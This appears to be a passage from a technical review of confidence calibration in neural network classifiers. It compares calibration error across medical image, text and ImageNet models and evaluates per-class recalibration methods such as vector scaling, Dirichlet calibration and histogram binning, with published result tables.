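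### Biomedical images

Medical datasets are often small and unbalanced, and calibration varies widely between them. The figures below are some of the pooled ECE values, in percent and before recalibration, that Chakraborty and colleagues published for eleven medical image datasets. Datasets with names ending in MNIST come from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical benchmarks.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-S | ViT-B |
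|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 8.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 9.3 |
| RetinaMNIST (eye photographs) | 10.3 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 10.9 | 8.6 |

Calibration usually depends more on the dataset than on the network, and no network was best calibrated on every dataset. On the eye photographs, however, two of the networks had three to four times the calibration error of the other three.

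Hekler and colleagues reached a different conclusion about architecture after fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on four medical datasets: breast ultrasound (780 images), skin lesions (10,015), chest X-rays (5,586) and retinal scans (109,309). The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution, which scans an image with small filters, suits the fine local patterns of medical images.

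In the results of Chakraborty and colleagues, however, the larger transformer had a lower ECE than any of the convolutional networks on both the chest X-rays and the skin lesions. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the advantage of convolutional networks in the other study may come from its training recipe rather than from convolution. The breast ultrasound results are also too noisy to settle the question. If a fifth of the 780 images serve as the test set, a calibrated model with a confidence of about 0.85, whose predictions fill ten bins evenly, would have an ECE of about 7%, compared with the measured 8 to 11%.

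Calibration on medical images may differ more between diagnoses than pooled scores show. In the intensive-care study by Lechuga López and colleagues, the X-ray model was far worse calibrated for some conditions than for others.

### Text classifiers

Ao and colleagues applied the same two scores to BERT and several related language models fine-tuned as text classifiers. On SST-2, a two-class set of film reviews, the pooled and per-class errors were nearly identical before recalibration. They were 6.1% and 6.2% for BERT, and both were 8.0% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The errors for both classes were in the same direction.

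On tweets, calibration error was much higher when measured by true class than when pooled. For RoBERTa classifying sentiment, the pooled ECE was 2.2% and the error by true class was 7.9%. Temperature scaling barely changed them, to 2.0% and 8.0%. For BERT classifying emotion, it lowered the pooled ECE from 4.5% to 1.7% but the error by true class only from 8.4% to 7.5%.

Chance explains less of this than on ImageNet because there are only a few classes, but differences in recall could explain nearly all of it. Suppose three classes are equally common, the model is always 72% confident, and 72% of its predictions of each class are correct, so every prediction is calibrated. If its recall is 85% for the first class, 70% for the second and 62% for the third, the calibration error by true class still averages about 8 points.

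BERT also had a pooled ECE of 5.8% on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts in twenty topics. Chakraborty and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered it only to 5.4%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found regions of opposite calibration error in large language models, but these regions were groups of similar inputs, not classes.

### Newer architectures

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger and more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether this still held for 180 image classifiers from sixteen families. The most accurate families of the time were also among the best calibrated, notably the non-convolutional Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling, but also more accurate.

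The amount of training data did not explain the differences between families. One ResNet design, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, had an ECE of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85% respectively after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues computed ECE with 100 equal-count bins on 40,000 test images, which puts the noise floor at roughly 1%. They suspect that the architecture itself is a major factor.

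The trend did not continue when Hekler and colleagues compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). The newer networks were systematically underconfident, which is easy to correct. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%.

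Ao and colleagues had already seen underconfidence in 2023. Their signed score was negative for nine of the thirteen ImageNet networks, among them ConvNeXt, BEiT and the Swin Transformer, and positive for the older ResNet, DenseNet and VGG designs. (Only the sign is useful here. The score should lie between −1 and 1, but the ImageNet values go down to −6.7.)

However, an architecture's name is a poor predictor of the size of its calibration error. Ao and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.6% for a ConvNeXt with 83.5% accuracy, which was less accurate than the one Hekler and colleagues tested. Temperature scaling cut the Swin Transformer's ECE from 8.7% to 2.1% in Ao and colleagues' study but hardly changed it in Hekler and colleagues' study, which used a different version.

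Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes of underconfidence, which include network design, pretraining data, and the regularisation and image augmentation used in modern training. Their skin-lesion experiment points towards training as the cause. On ImageNet, the newer networks became better calibrated as image corruption increased, but after fine-tuning on skin lesions, the same designs became worse calibrated with corruption, as older networks do.

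Both studies pool all the classes in their main results. Their test sets were too small for much per-class analysis, since 40,000 images leave about 40 for each ImageNet class and the 45,000 that Hekler and colleagues used leave about 45. With so few images, a calibration gap in a single class would have to be nearly 20 points to be reliably detectable. If a network is underconfident at every level of confidence, most of its classes are probably underconfident too, so pooling them cancels little of the error.

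### Changes in the images

Pooled ECE can even improve on images that are harder to classify. Classifiers are less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 test photographs. Hekler and colleagues found that moving to it lowered the ECE of the three newer networks by 2.2 to 3.7 points and raised that of the older ones by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Accuracy fell more than confidence on the new photographs, which offset some of the newer networks' underconfidence.

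A lower pooled score does not mean that each class is better calibrated. Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration on corrupted images, because it raises an underconfident network's confidence to suit the original images. On heavily corrupted images, EVA's ECE was up to 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration.

Calibration depends as much on the kind of corruption as on its strength. Chakraborty and colleagues took a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on corrupted versions of the test images. Its average ECE was 15.7% at the mildest of five levels and 33.0% at the most severe. At the most severe level, ECE ranged from 17% for changes in brightness to 57% for impulse noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image.

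### Does a well-calibrated architecture stay well calibrated?

Tao and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over from one dataset to another. They ranked their 6,466 trained networks with distinct connections by pooled ECE on each of the three datasets, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. The coefficient is the share of network pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

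A design's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on ImageNet16-120. Among the thousand most accurate designs, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 was negative. Ranks agreed better between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which both have at least a hundred classes. The pattern was similar for the study's eleven vision transformers and for other calibration measures.

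The two CIFAR sets come from the same source but share no images, so the weak correlation between networks' calibration on the two is less surprising than Tao and colleagues suggest when they say the images are the same. Some of the change in ranking between datasets is also due to chance. ImageNet16-120 has only 3,000 test images, so measured accuracy can easily be off by a percentage point, and networks with similar calibration will change order from one test set to another. Chance weakens a correlation but would not normally make it negative across a thousand networks.

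They conclude that researchers cannot use results on one dataset to choose a well-calibrated architecture for another. The ranks come from pooled scores, and they give no reason to expect the pattern of errors across classes to carry over any better, since the classes change with the dataset.

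## Recalibrating each class separately

A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence about one class and underconfidence about another, because it moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction. If β stands for 1/T, the logarithm of the confidence changes with β at the rate

(highest logit) − Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ.

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logits, so it cannot exceed the highest logit. The rate is therefore never negative, which means that lowering the temperature never reduces a prediction's confidence and raising the temperature never increases it.

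More held-out data does not help. Log-loss is lowest when the logit of the true class equals Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ on average over the held-out cases. This is a single condition on all the classes together, and errors in different classes can cancel in it much as they do in global ECE. Treating the classes differently takes at least one parameter per class:

| Method | Held-out cases used for each class | Parameters for K classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | Can it change the predicted class? |
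|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | all, for all classes together | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Temperature per predicted class | those predicted as the class | K | 10 | 1,000 | no |
| Vector scaling | all | 2K | 20 | 2,000 | yes |
| Dirichlet calibration | all | K² + K | 110 | 1,001,000 | yes |
| Top-label histogram binning, 15 bins | those predicted as the class | 15K | 150 | 15,000 | no |
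| Classwise histogram binning, 15 bins | all | 15K | 150 | 15,000 | yes |

### Scaling methods with parameters for each class

Vector scaling replaces each logit zₖ by wₖzₖ + bₖ before the softmax, with a separate weight wₖ and offset bₖ for each class. It fits them all together by minimising log-loss on the held-out cases. At the minimum, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out cases. The offsets can also undo the higher logits that frequent classes gain from long-tailed training, provided the held-out cases have the same mix of classes as the deployment data.

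Dirichlet calibration, from Kull and colleagues, starts from the network's probabilities instead of its logits:

**p**′ = softmax(W ln **p** + **b**)

W is a K × K matrix of weights and **b** is a list of K offsets. The method is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. If the network's outputs for the images of each class follow one, Bayes' rule gives exactly this formula. Temperature scaling is the special case with 1/T on the diagonal of W and zeros everywhere else.

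The off-diagonal weights let the probability of one class affect the probability of another. In a network that reads house numbers, one of these weights raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability, and the recalibrated network confused the two classes 26 fewer times.

With a hundred classes, Dirichlet calibration has 10,100 parameters, and the usual held-out set has about 5,000 images. Guo and colleagues had already seen matrix scaling, the same method applied to logits, overfit badly. Kull and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the log-loss:

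λ · (average squared off-diagonal weight) + μ · (average squared offset)

The diagonal weights are not penalized, so each class can still have its own weight. Cross-validation within the held-out set determines λ and μ. Strong penalties leave little more than one weight per class.

A third approach uses a separate temperature for each predicted class. If the network predicts "cat" for an image, this approach divides all of that image's logits by the temperature for "cat". *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) treats this as one case of a general procedure, which groups the held-out cases by predicted class and fits a recalibration method of any kind to each group separately.

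In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the network was overconfident about A and underconfident about B. Suppose the held-out set has exactly the same proportions and the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities. The best temperatures are then 1.35 for images labelled A, 0.72 for B and 1 for C. These give confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, which match the accuracy for each class.

| Method | Parameters | Top-label ECE | Full calibration error |
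|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Temperature per predicted class | 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Vector scaling | 6 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The separate temperatures still divide the remaining 0.3 equally between B and C on images labelled A, although C is twice as common among them. Vector scaling gives B 0.11 and C 0.19, close to the true 0.10 and 0.20. Dirichlet calibration reproduces every frequency, but it has 12 parameters for a problem with only three different inputs. On real data, having this many parameters also lets it fit noise.

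### Results on fourteen networks

Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 14 networks, and for most networks they set aside 5,000 or 6,000 training images for recalibration. The table gives classwise-ECE, summed over the classes. The last column uses the two penalties described above, and the column before it uses an ordinary penalty on large weights. SD stands for stochastic depth, a training method that skips layers at random.

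| Network | None | Temperature | Vector | Dirichlet, ordinary penalty | Dirichlet, two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 0.104 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 0.114 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 SD | 0.086 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
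| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-32 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 0.424 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.402 | 0.240 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.470 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.330 | 0.186 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.203 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.416 | 0.201 | 0.194 | 0.359 | 0.186 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 SD | 0.375 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0.373 | 0.189 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.171 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
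| House numbers, ConvNet | 0.159 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| House numbers, ResNet-152 SD | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error for most networks. On the wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, it halves the error, and Dirichlet calibration with the two penalties lowers it further. Temperature scaling reduces the same network's log-loss from 0.382 to 0.191, and Dirichlet calibration reduces it to 0.182, so temperature scaling achieves about 95% of the improvement in log-loss with only one parameter.

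Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration with the two penalties each beat temperature scaling on 11 of the 14 networks, though one of these wins was by only 0.001. Temperature scaling worked best on the CIFAR-100 ConvNet and the house-number ResNet, which was already well calibrated. Vector scaling had the best average rank for classwise-ECE, but Kull and colleagues found no statistically significant winner among the class-specific methods.

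Per-class parameters helped the LeNets most. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling barely changed the score, while the other methods cut it by about 70%. Guo and colleagues had found that a LeNet's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A temperature has little to correct in that case, and the remaining errors are probably differences between classes.

On CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration with the ordinary penalty scored far worse than temperature scaling on five of the six networks. The penalty therefore matters at least as much as the method.

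Kull and colleagues also tested whether the interactions between classes help, by taking matrix scaling with the two penalties and setting its off-diagonal weights to zero. Log-loss stayed almost the same for six networks and became significantly worse for eight. For these eight, matrix scaling also had lower log-loss than vector scaling, and again when they retrained all but one of the networks on two more splits of the data. Some networks therefore make errors involving particular pairs of classes, which a separate correction for each class cannot remove.

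### A temperature per predicted class in practice

Panchenko and colleagues argue that vector scaling is less flexible in practice than its number of parameters suggests. Late in training, the class weight vectors in a network's last layer tend towards equal lengths and equal distances from one another, a pattern called neural collapse. A temperature rescales these vectors but preserves their symmetry, while unequal scaling weights break it. If log-loss favours the symmetry, fitting all the classes at once will tend to produce equal scaling weights, which amounts to temperature scaling. Fitting each predicted class separately avoids this tendency.

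This argument is a heuristic, and the results on the 14 networks are evidence against a strong version of it, since vector scaling clearly found differences between classes there. The measured gains from separate temperatures are also modest. On an image classifier that sorts scanned documents into 16 classes, separate temperatures gave a 27% lower global ECE and a 10% lower classwise-ECE than a single temperature. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the reductions were 13% and 4%, both smaller than one standard deviation across the test folds. For a classifier of film reviews, separate temperatures raised classwise-ECE by 15%. More flexible methods carry more risk. Isotonic regression fitted separately to each predicted class gave the ResNet-56 a 38% higher global ECE than one-versus-rest isotonic regression.

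Class temperatures can also help estimate a network's accuracy on new images without labels. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) do this by averaging the network's confidence. For each predicted class, they choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on labelled held-out cases. This removes the class's signed gap between confidence and accuracy on those cases, but overconfidence and underconfidence within the class can still cancel out.

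They tested this on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on skin lesions, under 197 kinds of change in the images. The class temperatures reduced the average error of the accuracy estimate only from 7.33 to 7.06 percentage points. Class-specific parameters helped another of their methods much more, reducing its error from 4.45 to 2.93 points. That method first applies a temperature and then counts the predictions above a confidence threshold. They fitted the class temperatures on the original images, and the small gain suggests that these temperatures correct little of the error that arises when the images change.

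### Histogram binning for each class

The top-label form of histogram binning, from Gupta and Ramdas, works as follows for each class:

1. Collect the held-out cases that the network assigns to the class.
2. Sort them by confidence and cut the list into bins of equal count.
3. Replace the confidence of every future prediction in a bin with the accuracy in that bin.

Binning only the predicted class's probability recalibrates that class and no others. Classwise binning sorts all held-out cases into bins by their probability for a given class, whatever the network predicted, and uses the frequency of that class in each bin as the recalibrated probability. Repeating this for every class produces K probabilities that need not add up to one.

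Since a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan, most researchers have divided these K probabilities by their sum, which can undo some of the correction. In the example of 1,000 images, classwise binning gives images labelled A probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.125 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.925, raises A's 0.7 to 0.76. On images labelled B, the sum is 1.11, so B's correct 0.9 falls to 0.81. Binning lowers classwise-ECE from 0.02 to 0, and the division raises it to 0.013.

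Nixon and colleagues compared ordinary histogram binning, which uses one set of bins for all classes, with a version that has separate bins for each predicted class. Their per-class score is a top-label score.

| Dataset and score | No recalibration | One set of bins | Bins for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, global ECE | 0.0245 | 0.0070 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10, per-class ECE | 0.0301 | 0.0212 | 0.0189 |
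| ImageNet, global ECE | 0.0669 | 0.0147 | 0.0831 |
| ImageNet, per-class ECE | 0.2237 | 0.1810 | 0.1561 |

One set of bins cut global ECE by 78% on ImageNet and 71% on CIFAR-10, but it cut the per-class error by only 19% and 30%. Pooled binning applies the same correction to every class, so it has the same limitation as a single temperature. (The captions of the original tables state that ECE overestimates the calibration error of histogram binning. The figures point the other way.)

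The CIFAR-10 rows are more trustworthy than the ImageNet rows. On ImageNet, the noise floor of the per-class score could be about 0.18, so the scores of 0.1810 and 0.1561 do not show how much miscalibration remained.

Global ECE on ImageNet rises from 0.0147 with one set of bins to 0.0831 with separate bins for each class, an increase too large to be noise in the test set. Overfitting can explain it. If recalibration sets each class's confidence to its accuracy on 25 held-out images, the noise in that accuracy becomes an error in the new confidence. These errors do not cancel in the pooled score, because two equally accurate classes that are assigned confidences of 0.72 and 0.88 by chance fall into different confidence bins.

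### How much data binning needs

Gupta and Ramdas prove a guarantee that holds for any network and any distribution of the data. If every bin has at least k held-out cases, the expected top-label ECE after top-label binning is at most

√(1/(2k)),

apart from a term that can be made as small as one likes. The same limit applies to classwise-ECE after classwise binning. The reason is that each new probability is a frequency observed in k cases. Such a frequency misses the true one by at most 1/(2√k) on average, and the worst case is a true frequency of 0.5. For k = 50 that is 0.07, and the proved bound is slightly looser at 0.1.

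A bound of 0.1 is of little use for a network that is already fairly well calibrated. The four CIFAR-10 networks in the study had a top-label ECE below 0.03 before recalibration. Lowering the bound to 0.05 requires 200 cases per bin, and lowering it to 0.02 requires 1,250. For classwise-ECE with a hundred classes, a bound of 0.1 is uninformative because the score cannot exceed 0.02. Actual errors are usually well below the bound because most confidences are near 1, where frequencies vary less.

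Gupta and Ramdas recommend 50 to 150 cases per bin, with more bins for classes that the network predicts more often. They tested this on the random forest for forest cover, using 40,671 held-out cases and 100 cases per bin. The rarest type had 183 cases, so it got a single bin. The calibration error became fairly even across the seven types. When they instead used 50 bins for every type, which left the rarest type with fewer than four cases per bin, calibration improved for the common types and got worse for the rare ones.

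### Binning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In their main comparison, Gupta and Ramdas used 15 bins per class, to match the other methods, and 5,000 held-out images. The classwise scores in the table are means over the classes, multiplied by 100.

| Network | Top-label ECE: none | Temperature | Top-label binning | Classwise-ECE: none | Temperature | Binning, renormalised | Classwise binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
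| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
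| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.129 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.139 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Classwise binning had the lowest classwise-ECE in all eight rows. Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration tied with it on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. Renormalising removed the advantage every time, and in five rows the score ended up higher than without any recalibration. (The study repeats the comparison for networks trained on a different loss, but the classwise figures for CIFAR-100 are identical to these, digit for digit, so one set is probably a copy of the other.)

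Top-label binning improved all four networks on CIFAR-10 and made all four worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, each class has about 50 held-out predictions, and one class has only 31. With 15 bins, that leaves two or three images per bin, so the new confidence is often 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ or 1. With three images per bin, the method guarantees only that the expected calibration error is at most 0.41. The failure is due as much to the fixed number of bins as to the method, since the paper's own rule of 50 cases per bin would give most classes a single bin.

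Classwise binning avoids this shortage, because all 5,000 images are available for every class. It scores well on CIFAR-100, but the probabilities it assigns are very low. With 15 bins, each bin holds 333 images, and a class has only about 50 images in the held-out set. Even if all 50 fall in the top bin, the highest probability the class can receive is 50/333, or 0.15. Each image also lands in the top bin of about seven classes on average, so several classes get similar small probabilities and it becomes hard to tell which one the network predicts. The effect resembles flattening the predictions, which also lowers classwise-ECE. The study compares three calibration errors and no proper scoring rule, so its results don't show this problem. With 100 bins of 50 images, the top bin would contain mostly images of the class.

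Dirichlet calibration did poorly in the same study, with a top-label ECE of 0.322 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. This does not contradict the results of Kull and colleagues, who tuned the penalties for each network, whereas Gupta and Ramdas ran every method with default settings.

### Partial corrections for small classes

A correction for one class replaces its unknown calibration gap with a noisy estimate. Suppose a network always has a confidence of 0.8, and the true accuracies of its classes vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. One can leave every class alone, correct each by the whole gap seen on held-out data, or correct each by the fraction of that gap that minimises the expected squared error. The typical (root-mean-square) error that remains is:

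| Held-out predictions per class | No class correction | Whole gap | Best fraction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.042 (28%) |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.031 (61%) |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.012 (94%) |

Below about 64 predictions per class, correcting each class fully is worse than doing nothing. A partial correction of the right size always helps on average, though only slightly for the smallest classes. The best fraction of the correction to apply is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.16/n), where n is the number of predictions for the class and 0.05 reflects how much the classes really differ.

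A penalty on class-specific parameters has a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* found that vector scaling overfits on ImageNet even with 25,000 held-out images. For a group of ConvNeXt networks, vector scaling gave a global ECE of 4.05%, compared with 3.67% for temperature scaling. Adding a penalty that pulls every weight towards 1, and using a loss that depends only on whether the predicted class is correct, reduced vector scaling's ECE to 1.37%. Temperature scaling with the new loss reached 2.25%, so part of the gain came from the loss alone.

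The same study's preferred method pools all the classes. It turns recalibration into one yes-or-no problem, whether the prediction is correct, and fits one set of bins to all the confidences. This brought the ConvNeXt networks to a global score of 0.52%, whereas one-versus-rest binning for each class left them at 5.13%. However, the authors expect no improvement in classwise calibration.

Li and colleagues group classes with similar numbers of predictions and fit one temperature per group. With one class per group, each class has its own temperature, and with all classes in one group, the method is ordinary temperature scaling. Grouping requires less data than fitting each class separately, but classes with similar numbers of predictions do not necessarily have similar errors.

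With any of these methods, it is worth comparing log-loss before and after recalibration on examples not used in the fit. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested recalibration on two-class tabular problems, where data per class is rarely as scarce as on ImageNet. Platt scaling, which fits one weight and one offset, improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases, and recalibration often made the strongest models worse. Part of the harm may come from holding out examples for recalibration, which leaves fewer for training.
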